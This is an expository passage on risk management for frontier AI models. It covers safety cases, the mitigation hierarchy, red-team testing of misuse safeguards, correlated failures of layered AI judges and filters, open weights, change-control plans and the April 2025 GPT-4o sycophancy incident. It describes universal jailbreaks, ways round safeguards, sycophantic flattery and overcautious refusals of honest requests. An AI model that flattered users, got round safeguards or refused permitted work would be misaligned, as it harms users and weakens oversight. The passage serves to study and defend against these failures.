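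An official who formally accepts a risk can still be wrong. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and it doesn't forbid any cell of its risk matrix. An official under pressure to deliver could therefore accept a high risk while following the procedure correctly. The requirement for the users' agreement offers some protection, but most people a frontier model could harm have no representative to agree or object on their behalf. A limit that the official cannot waive would protect them better.

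### Whether risks can be traded

Each hazard can meet its own limit while the system as a whole remains too dangerous. Suppose a regulator permits at most 5 expected deaths a year from any one risk and 10 from all of a model's risks combined. A model with three risks of 4 expected deaths each meets the individual limit, but its total of 12 is too high. A second model, with risks of 7, 1 and 1, stays within the total but exceeds the individual limit. A regulator who checked only one of the limits would approve one of these models.

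According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers' policies tend to focus on individual risks and often omit the overall risk or leave it implicit. Established risk management can combine individual risks using methods such as a weighted sum. Its "globally at least equivalent" principle accepts an adverse risk if the system reduces other risks by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues regard it as an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a frontier model unacceptable overall.

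The argument for trading harms off against benefits is strongest when a system prevents the same kind of harm it causes. If a hospital robot causes two serious errors a year but prevents ten that tired staff would have made, vetoing it because of the two errors leaves patients with eight more serious errors a year. The patients who benefit also come from the same group as those who are harmed, and nobody knows beforehand who will benefit and who will be harmed.

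The trade-off is rarely this simple for frontier models. A model may speed up medical research and also help someone build a weapon, but the people who gain from the research may not be those the weapon would kill. The benefit is also hard to measure, and the developer is usually the one who estimates it. Some harms shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all, as with the screening system that made fewer mistakes overall by treating women worse. Even an indisputable benefit justifies a serious risk only if the developer can't get the benefit without the risk, so the hospital should still try to remove the two errors.

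Adding up expected harms also leaves out the chance of a very large accident, which depends on how the risks are related. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each of two attacks, either of which would kill 1,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths whether or not the attacks are related. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 1 in 10,000, but if one trick defeats the safeguards against both, it could be as high as 1 in 100. A regulator with a separate limit for accidents that kill 2,000 people might accept the first situation and reject the second.

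Using both kinds of limit therefore seems best. Severe, irreversible and rights-based harms would each have a limit that no benefit elsewhere can offset, and total risk would also have a limit. Developers could trade off risks against each other if those risks are below their individual limits. This rule will sometimes block a system that would have done more good than harm, which is easier to accept for a model that could cause a catastrophe than for a hospital robot.

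### A small safety case

The signatory still needs to know why the evidence supports the decision, which test reports alone don't show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Some proposals for frontier AI would use a safety case to argue that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold throughout a model's deployment.

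The refund agent needs a much smaller one. Its main claim is that the agent, when it receives only text and can refund up to €100 per order, will lose no more than €300 a month to ineligible requests. The claim rests on four others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent pays at most 0.75% of ineligible requests | Scripted conversations without a wrong payment |
| It handles at most 1,000 such requests a month | Past records, and an alarm that switches off automatic refunds after 1,000 refusals |
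| A wrong refund averages at most €40 | Payment records |
| The shop runs the version it tested | A log of changes to the model, instructions and tools |

If all four are true, the main claim follows, because 0.0075 × 1,000 × €40 = €300. Writing the argument down makes it clear that the test doesn't support the first claim. The shop's 1,000 clean conversations were equivalent to only about 294 independent ones, which gave an upper bound of roughly 1%, or €400 a month. The case therefore fails, even though the agent made no mistakes in the test. Another 400 clean conversations, from 16 new templates of 25 prompts each, would raise the equivalent to about 412 and lower the bound to 0.73%, or €291 a month.

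The case still has a flaw, because the alarm counts refusals. A message that reliably fools the agent would never set it off, even if the message spread. The shop needs an alarm that counts the refunds it pays. More test conversations would probably not have revealed this flaw, because they test the first claim and the flaw is in the second.

### Leveson's objection

The people who wrote that case had little reason to look for the flaw, since their task was to show that the agent was acceptable. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this kind of objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. People who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for evidence that supports it and may overlook or explain away evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research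 suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and may be impossible, to produce.

The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes the inquiry's phrase "culture of paper safety", which describes organisations that spend their time on elaborate arguments and little of it on making the system safe.

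Unknown hazards are a separate problem, because even an unbiased author can't argue about a danger that nobody has identified. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on Leveson, note that safety cases suit mature technical systems and lose value when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. The risks of frontier AI fit all three descriptions. A tidy safety case covering biological weapons and cyberattacks could give a signatory false confidence about a failure outside both categories.

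Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the belief that teams write them only at the end of development. A team that starts its case during design can still change the design if the safety argument doesn't work. They find the risk of confirmation bias credible, but a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) is less convinced. He knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators, and he sees no systematic difference in how assessors approach the two. If he is right, the bias comes from wanting approval, and a checklist of required measures would not remove it.

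The accident record hasn't settled whether safety cases prevent accidents. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, singles out Leveson's "bold statement" that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, claims that the recurring major accidents in North Sea oil stopped once safety cases became compulsory there. Neither observation is strong evidence about cause, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any regime and a new regime usually brings other changes. Major accidents are also rare enough that a period without one can be luck.

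A system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is seriously flawed, as another reply from the mailing list points out, but this doesn't help someone who has to decide beforehand. Under the stopping rule, the decision depends on how probable an unacceptable risk is given the evidence. A bad argument leaves that probability high even if the system later turns out to be harmless, so the decision-maker can refuse permission without proof of danger.

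Alongside confirmation bias, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the criticism that safety cases express confidence and uncertainty poorly. An argument that ends with "acceptably safe" doesn't give the signatory the probability that the rule requires. The author of the case could state one, but an author who wants approval will tend to choose a low number. So a separate team, rewarded for finding ways the system could be unsafe, should write a case against release and give its own estimate. If the two teams estimate 0.5% and 5%, and the limit is 1%, the signatory knows that the decision depends on their disagreement and can ask which claim in the argument causes it.

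## Mitigating a risk and testing what remains

When a system exceeds its acceptance criterion, the team must choose what kind of mitigation to try. In its first test, the refund agent paid 12 of 1,000 ineligible requests, some because customers claimed a manager had approved the refund. The shop could make the refund tool look up approvals in the shop's own records, so that nothing a customer writes counts as approval. It could add a filter that stops suspicious messages, or a daily cap on refunds. It could also warn customers that false claims are fraud.

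These options follow Guide 51's order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Guide 51 requires guards where a safer design can't reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, and it doesn't accept information as a substitute for safer design or guards. The lookup works even against a false approval that nobody at the shop has thought of. The filter works only if it detects the message, and the warning depends on the people it is meant to stop being honest.

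A safer design is rarely enough by itself. The shop still needs the cap because a customer can lie about a broken vase, and no record can show whether the claim is true. ISO/IEC also mention complementary equipment, such as an emergency stop. For the shop, this would be a switch that turns off automatic refunds.

### The hierarchy applied to AI models

Ziosi and colleagues arrange mitigations for frontier models in a similar order, starting with training data, followed by model behaviour, the surrounding system, and measures that help other organisations protect themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes between safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output and those that stop the user from reaching the system. The table combines both classifications.

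| Where the mitigation acts | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts on a dangerous subject | Filtering makes errors, and users may supply the missing knowledge |
| Model behaviour | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Attackers can get around the training or reverse it |
| Surrounding system | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring | It has to recognise harm, and somebody has to keep it running |
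| Access | Identity checks, a list of approved customers | It shuts out legitimate users, and approved accounts can still cause harm |
| Information | Documentation, incident reports | It reduces risk only if somebody acts on it |

Filtering the training data comes closest to inherently safe design, because a model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have. The evidence that this works is mixed. According to Ziosi and colleagues, filtering may robustly prevent models from learning complex scientific and engineering subjects, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering is also difficult because whether a text is harmful depends on context, and internet text comes in many languages.

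Refusal training looks like a design measure because it changes the model itself, but people can bypass it as they can a guard. One public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. "Unlearning" tries to remove a capability after training. It suppresses the capability in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. For a release decision, it seems safer to count both refusal training and unlearning as guards.

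Monitoring doesn't reduce risk by itself either. An alarm at midnight helps only if it switches something off or wakes somebody who can.

### How the second test differs

The first test measures what the model can do without safeguards. After mitigation, the developer needs to know how much harm still gets through, which the first test doesn't measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure this. The developer's model has already failed the first test, because the version that answers every request would help novices cause large-scale harm.

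1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm.
2. A red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer records how long each tester spends and how many requests succeed, and scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model).
3. The developer tests some safeguards separately. For example, it doesn't ban testers' accounts, which would interrupt the test, but adds the time that a ban would have cost them.
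4. A risk model converts this extra effort into an estimate of how many people would still attempt the harm and succeed.
5. The developer compares the added risk with its threshold and does not release the model if the risk is too high.

Here is a simplified version of the fourth step. Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 40 weeks without the model, 10 weeks with the unprotected model, and 25 weeks with the protected one. Each year, 20 people would be willing to spend 10 weeks on it, 3 of them would be willing to spend 25, and 1 would be willing to spend 40. If everyone who puts in the required time succeeds, the model adds 19 successes a year without safeguards and 2 with them. The safeguards remove almost 90% of the added risk, but the model still fails if the limit is one added success a year.

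Weak testing favours release in both tests, because poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is and a poor red team makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more competent on average than the novices they represent, with similar resources and a good incentive to succeed. They also want the tested safeguards to be no stronger than those in the released product. Even then, the result covers only novices with less than $30,000 and one route to harm, so the risk from a well-funded group would need a separate argument.

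The second test also needs new cases. If the shop used its 12 failed conversations to repair the agent, repeating them mainly shows that the agent has learned those 12. This is a particular danger for frontier models because developers routinely add successful attacks to the training data for their models and filters.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends stating the requirement, including which attackers the safeguards have to stop, before collecting any evidence. It also recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The institute's own results show why outside testing is useful. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is a reusable way around the safeguards that works across a range of harmful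 requests.

The effort required to get past protections against biological misuse did rise between tests of two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. That is a real improvement, but 7 hours is short compared with the 15 weeks in the example above. A novice would take far longer than the expert, unless somebody published the method.

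Safeguards also vary widely between developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For two models, the cost was under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the other two and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI cautions that this result doesn't show the models are secure, because it tested only a selection of known types of attack and a skilled attacker could do better. Developers can't assume that a more capable model will be better protected, since the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards.

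### Two layers that each miss 10%

Every safeguard misses something, so developers combine several, which is called defence in depth. The usual argument for it is that the miss rates multiply. If a model's refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and a separate filter also misses 10%, the two together let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The single technique leaves a 1% risk, while the ten together leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided their failures are independent. Independence means that knowing one technique has failed doesn't change the probability that another has. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), nuclear engineers make independence a design requirement so that a single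 cause can't defeat several layers of protection at once.

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as emergency shutdown valves, has a simple correction for shared causes. The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into a fraction β that comes from a cause common to all the components and a fraction 1 − β that is independent. Engineers apply it to equipment failures, but the same arithmetic works for missed requests. If each layer misses a proportion *p*, two layers together miss

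β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

With *p* = 10% and β = 20%, this is 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%. The filter still removes most of what the first layer misses, but the share that gets through both is about 2.6 times the 1% given by multiplication.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Two layers miss | Three layers miss | Ten layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.5% |
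| 20% | 2.6% | 2.05% | 2% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5% |

If a fifth of failures share a common cause, adding layers can never bring the total failure rate below 2%. The ten techniques from the illustration would then fail twice as often as the single good one. The last column is somewhat pessimistic, because the model assumes a common cause defeats every layer, and with ten layers one might well still work.

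A β of 20% is plausible. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, where a standard handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. Engineers with decades of experience had overestimated how independent failures were, and AI developers, who have only a few years of experience, probably do the same.

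Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* advises looking for common causes by checking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff or procedures. AI safeguards often have many such similarities. A filter may be a smaller version of the model it protects, and the same team may have trained both on the same examples of harmful requests. If those examples are nearly all in English, both the filter and the model may do badly in Welsh.

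#### Measurements on AI safeguards

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often such layers fail together, using 560 actions that an AI agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a production database. Some layers were AI judges, language models that decide whether to permit an action. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of the action for known patterns.

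| Combination | Misses separately | Predicted if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the result for the two judges corresponds to a β of about 46%. The fixed rules were less accurate than the second judge but caught much more of what the first judge missed. Yang also found that an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by at least a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A developer that buys the most accurate filter available may therefore catch nothing that its existing checks miss.

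These results come from one preprint, and nobody tried to defeat the layers during the test. The rules also had an advantage because they were developed partly on the actions used in the test. On a separate collection, they missed 52.9%. Some of the overlap between the judges' failures may come from hard cases, which would make even unrelated judges fail together. The cause of the overlap matters for repairing the layers, but the release decision doesn't depend on it because the harm gets through either way.

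Using models from different companies may not prevent shared failures. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. A much earlier study found the same pattern in programs written by people.

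A claim of defence in depth therefore needs a test of the whole stack, with the same requests going through every layer. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 trials without a miss to show directly that the stack misses at most 1% of requests. People multiply the results of separate tests partly because this takes fewer trials. About 30 trials without a miss show that one layer misses at most 10%, and multiplying the limits for two such layers gives 1%. But that calculation assumes the layers fail independently, while the extra trials in the full test provide evidence about whether they do. Even a good result only describes the requests in the test, and an attacker will look for requests that every layer misses.

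### Restricted access

Filters and refusals have to recognise a harmful request, but restricted access doesn't, because it limits who can make requests at all. It therefore gives some protection against weaknesses that nobody has found yet. It also complements an AI filter, since an identity check doesn't read the request and should fail for different reasons. Their failures are not fully independent, because a well-funded attacker will be better at getting past both.

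Restricting access to a model mostly burdens legitimate users. Suppose 100 attackers and 50,000 honest security researchers apply to use a model that finds flaws in software, and the vetting rejects 95% of the attackers and 20% of the researchers. It keeps out 95 attackers and 10,000 researchers. Some of those researchers would have found and repaired flaws, so the restriction also adds a little to the risk it is supposed to reduce. The developer also learns less about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

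Vetting can't stop five attackers from getting in, or an approved customer from losing a password. It also does little to prevent a model from causing harm while working for an honest user. And it becomes less useful over time, because building a model with a given ability tends to get cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes widely available. It estimated the lag between closed and open models at four to eight months in 2025. An access limit that lasts six months is far more useful if software companies use the time to repair their products. This is the reason for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview model.

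### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the system around the model. Users can switch off the filters and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. Of the mitigations in the table, only filtering the training data still offers much protection, and the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how targeted and effective that filtering can be.

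The second test for an open release should therefore resemble the first. Testers should remove every safeguard a user could remove, and check how little further training it takes to restore an ability the developer has removed. Testing the model behind the developer's filters provides almost no evidence about the risk of releasing its weights.

Some developers have begun to treat the two kinds of release differently. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Z.AI instead warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released its weights. This leaves the model as dangerous as before but gives it fewer targets. Repairs to those systems also last, unlike a filter on the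 model. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* reported that DeepSeek had also adopted restrictions on opening weights.

With open weights, a hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and outside researchers can study the model in detail. Developers can usually delay releasing the weights without losing these benefits, but they cannot undo a release. For a model near a threshold, it therefore seems better to offer hosted access first and decide about the weights some months later.

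### Mitigations that create new risks

Suppose the repaired refund agent stops paying ineligible requests but now refuses 3% of honest ones. If the shop receives 10,000 honest requests a month at €40 each, the agent withholds €12,000 from customers who are owed the money, while saving the shop about €480. It would still get a perfect score on a test with only ineligible requests.

Ziosi and colleagues describe similar effects in frontier models. Training on human approval can make a model sycophantic, so that it tells users what they want to hear. Guardrails can block legitimate work, and unjustified confidence in a fragile mitigation can lead to a release the evidence doesn't support. Other side effects are easier to overlook. Monitoring creates a store of private conversations that someone could steal, and a person who approves hundreds of routine refunds a day may stop reading them. Reweighting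 a biased model to protect one group can shift the errors to another.

The second test needs its own limits for side effects, such as a maximum share of honest requests refused. Without them, the easiest way for a system to pass is to refuse nearly everything. The team should set these limits before the repair, for the same reason that it sets the main criterion before the first test.

### When to stop trying

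If the risk is still unacceptable after mitigation, trying again is nearly always the most attractive option, because it costs little compared with the money already spent. But each new attempt gives the system another chance to pass the test by luck. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If the team makes three changes that achieve nothing and runs a fresh test after each, the chance that at least one version passes is 75%. The team should therefore record every attempt and use more trials to test later ones.

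The pattern of results can also show that another attempt is pointless. If the limit is 1% and 20% of the layers' failures have a common cause, the third layer brings the total to 2.05% and the fourth to just over 2%. Another layer of the same kind can't bring it down to 1%. The team has to find a different kind of safeguard or change the design, and if it can do neither, it should stop. It should also stop if each repair moves the harm somewhere else, if the side effects cancel the benefit, or if nobody can devise a credible test of the remaining risk.

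People who have worked on a system for two years are badly placed to judge when to stop trying to repair it. Before the first repair, the official who accepts the risk could set the number of attempts and the improvement each must achieve. If those attempts fail, the team can remove the unsafe function and keep the rest of the product. For example, a shop that can't make its AI agent safe enough to pay refunds can have the agent collect the details and an employee make the payment.

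## When a decision must be reopened

Suppose the shop completes its extra tests and adds the missing alarm, and the managing director approves the refund agent. The approval depends on the claims in the safety case, including that refunds stop at €100. If the shop raises the limit to €500 in November, the signed approval does not cover the changed agent.

An approval can expire for at least eight reasons, and each sends the team back to a different point in the cycle.

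| What has happened | Who is likely to notice first | Where the cycle restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Time has passed | Nobody, unless the risk owner has set a date | Scope and criteria |
| The developer has trained the model further | The developer | Identification, then all the tests |
| The system has new tools or permissions | The engineer who connects them | Identification |
| New kinds of users have arrived | Sales and support staff | Scope, then identification |
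| Somebody has found a better way to elicit an ability | Outside researchers and users | Analysis, using the better method |
| The threat has changed | Security agencies, fraud investigators | Analysis, and any threshold derived from it |
| An incident has occurred | The victims, or whoever monitors the system | Mitigation to contain the harm, then identification |
| The original test was flawed | The testers, or somebody who repeats their work | Analysis, for every decision that used the test |

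The point where the cycle restarts determines how much of the old evidence is still useful. Better elicitation changes the estimate of a known risk, so the list of hazards can stay the same. A new tool can create a pathway to harm that no test covered. If the shop lets the agent change delivery addresses, the refund tests remain correct but don't measure the risk of stolen parcels.

A change in the threat can end an approval even if the model stays the same. The earlier example used a tolerance of 5 added deaths a year, 50 attackers a year and 100 deaths per successful attack. A model that raised the success rate by 0.08 percentage points would add 4 deaths a year and pass. If the number of attackers doubled, the same model would add 8 deaths a year and fail.

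A flawed test may affect the most decisions, because developers reuse tests. A scoring error found in one model's test casts doubt on every approval based on that test, including approvals for older models that nobody is working on any more.

People outside the responsible organisation are the first to notice several of these triggers, so Robbins and colleagues include a protocol for reported issues in their assurance plan. It sets out how reports arrive, who is responsible for them, and the deadlines for reviewing a problem, resolving it and validating the solution. Without deadlines, a report can go unresolved for months while the approval remains in force.

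### Monitoring as a source of evidence

Monitoring lets the shop count the dishonest requests it could only estimate before release. Robbins and colleagues' plan also specifies who monitors the system and how, for example through automated recording, audits and incident reports.

The team still has to decide how many wrong refunds should reopen the decision. The shop's safety case allows 0.75% of the 1,000 ineligible requests each month to succeed, an average of 7.5 wrong refunds. Suppose wrong refunds occur independently and the weekly check of the accounts finds all of them. The table shows how often two possible triggers would reopen the decision.

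| Wrong refunds in a month that trigger a review | Chance of a review if the average is 7.5 | Chance of a review if the average doubles to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 22% | 93% |
| 14 or more | 2% | 64% |

The lower trigger would cause two or three unnecessary reviews a year in a system running exactly at its limit, but it would nearly always detect a doubling of wrong refunds within a month. The shop could use both triggers, having an employee read the conversations at 10 wrong refunds and switching off automatic refunds at 14.

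Monitoring can only detect what someone records. If the shop counts wrong refunds but not honest customers the agent turns away, it could miss a harmful change.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Reopening the whole decision for every change is slow. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes how makers of AI medical devices submit repeated requests as they update their software and sometimes wait over a year for approval. A maker facing that wait may leave a known weakness in place.

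The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, offers an alternative. A maker can describe future changes in its application, and the agency reviews them together with the device. Congress gave these plans a basis in law in December 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. It has the same three-part structure as the December 2024 edition, in which FDA asks the maker for:

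1. **A description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. It states how often updates will come, whether people or software will apply them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. **A modification protocol.** This covers how the maker will collect new data and keep the test data away from its developers. It also covers what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a drift in the data or a date. The maker fixes the tests and acceptance criteria, and explains how it will install updates, inform users and monitor the results.
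3. **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

The plan covers changes that would normally need a new submission. A maker might retrain its model on more data of the same kind, accept images from another manufacturer's scanner, add a limited new input such as the patient's age, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients the FDA originally authorised it for. If the change is in the plan and passes the agreed tests, the maker can install it without asking the FDA again. If the change fails, the maker must record the failure and drop the change, unless an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan.

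A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and the FDA considers most changes to the device's target medical conditions or patients too hard to assess in advance. A maker will probably need a new submission for a significant change that the plan doesn't list, or for a listed change carried out by a method other than the plan's. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. A maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of the device or an injunction.

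The protocol compares each new version with the original device as well as the previous version. This guards against the moving baseline described earlier.

#### Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, doctors are to use its output as additional information when deciding on referrals. An update that used the output in place of a specialist's diagnosis would therefore fall outside any change plan.

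*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the device returns to version 1 when that information is missing. The team, which includes IMVARIA staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease.

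| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol allowed version 2 to be at most 10 percentage points worse on either measure. Version 2 passed easily, because the lower ends of both intervals are far above −10. It identified three more patients and raised three fewer false alarms, but both intervals include zero, so the result doesn't establish that version 2 is better.

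A 10-point margin allows considerable decline. With a sample like this one, a version that identified 4 points fewer patients could still pass. If each update were compared only with its predecessor, three such updates could reduce the share of patients identified from 41% to 29%. If each were compared with the original instead, the second update would probably fail because it would be 8 points down.

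The update also has the original's weaknesses. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions identified only 11.8% of those with the disease. IMVARIA had also used the same 300 patients to validate version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison precise, but each reuse gives developers another chance to tailor the software to those particular patients. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

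It is somewhat unclear when the plan took effect. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say it was part of the device's original authorisation. But FDA (2025) lists a separate clearance for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", the abbreviation for such plans, on 7 November 2025, and FDA's clearance letter told the company that the decision included a review of the plan. The later date seems more likely. The date matters because IMVARIA had to set the margin before it saw the results.

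Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. The researchers who did the count call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. One possible barrier is that makers don't know early enough what they will want to change.

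### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

General-purpose models change more often than medical devices, usually without a regulator's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

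OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company released the update. Automated tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

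Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not specifically asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

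The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the test could hardly have exposed the problem.

The testers' impressions should have carried more weight because a delay would have done so little harm. If a bad release was nine times as harmful as another week of testing, then under the stopping rule described earlier, waiting was the better choice whenever the probability of a bad release was above 10%. The same vague objection from several experienced testers could reasonably raise the probability that high.

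OpenAI reversed the update in stages:

- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** the update went out to users.
- **Sunday 27 April:** after two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

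OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can now block a release. The company committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. The new rule on testers' impressions addresses the actual mistake, but OpenAI didn't say how strong an objection has to be, so a manager who wants to release an update can still decide the testers' doubts are too slight to count.

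### Change plans for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act contains a version of the FDA's idea. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in the first one. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, which is the main difficulty for a general-purpose model.

The FDA can approve changes in advance because the device's intended use stays fixed. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan for such changes does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A new frontier model is close to an unrestricted replacement, and its developer can't list every ability that may change, so it should go through the whole cycle.

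Smaller updates are better candidates for advance approval. A developer's plan could allow a new filter, or retraining meant only to stop a known jailbreak, provided that the updated model passes a fixed set of tests. The plan could also state which results would end the advance approval, such as a score above an early-warning threshold. A developer acting alone could make its plan as permissive as it liked, so an outside reviewer would have to take the FDA's role.

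Such a plan probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because criteria OpenAI fixed in advance would likely have left out sycophancy too. But the FDA's impact assessment covers the combined effect of all the changes, and OpenAI's early view was that changes which looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem together. A requirement to assess the combination might have led somebody to take the testers' unease more seriously.

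Advance approval works better for organisations that use a model for one purpose. The shop knows what its agent is for, so it could approve new versions of the underlying model in advance, provided they pass the same scripted conversations. The approval would not cover new tools or higher refund limits. This works only if the supplier tells the shop when the model changes. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

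### Calendar triggers and event triggers

A calendar trigger reopens a decision on a set date, while an event trigger reopens it when a specified event happens. Calendar triggers are useful for gradual changes that nobody would report, such as a slow improvement in attackers' methods. However, they require repeated testing even when nothing has changed, and any harm that a change causes between dates continues until the next one.

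A simple model shows how to balance these costs. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *λ* the average number of unnoticed harmful changes a month, and *h* the monthly harm from each until a review finds it. With a review every *T* months, a change that arrives at a random time goes unnoticed for *T*/2 months on average. The average monthly cost is

*c*/*T* + *λhT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λh*).

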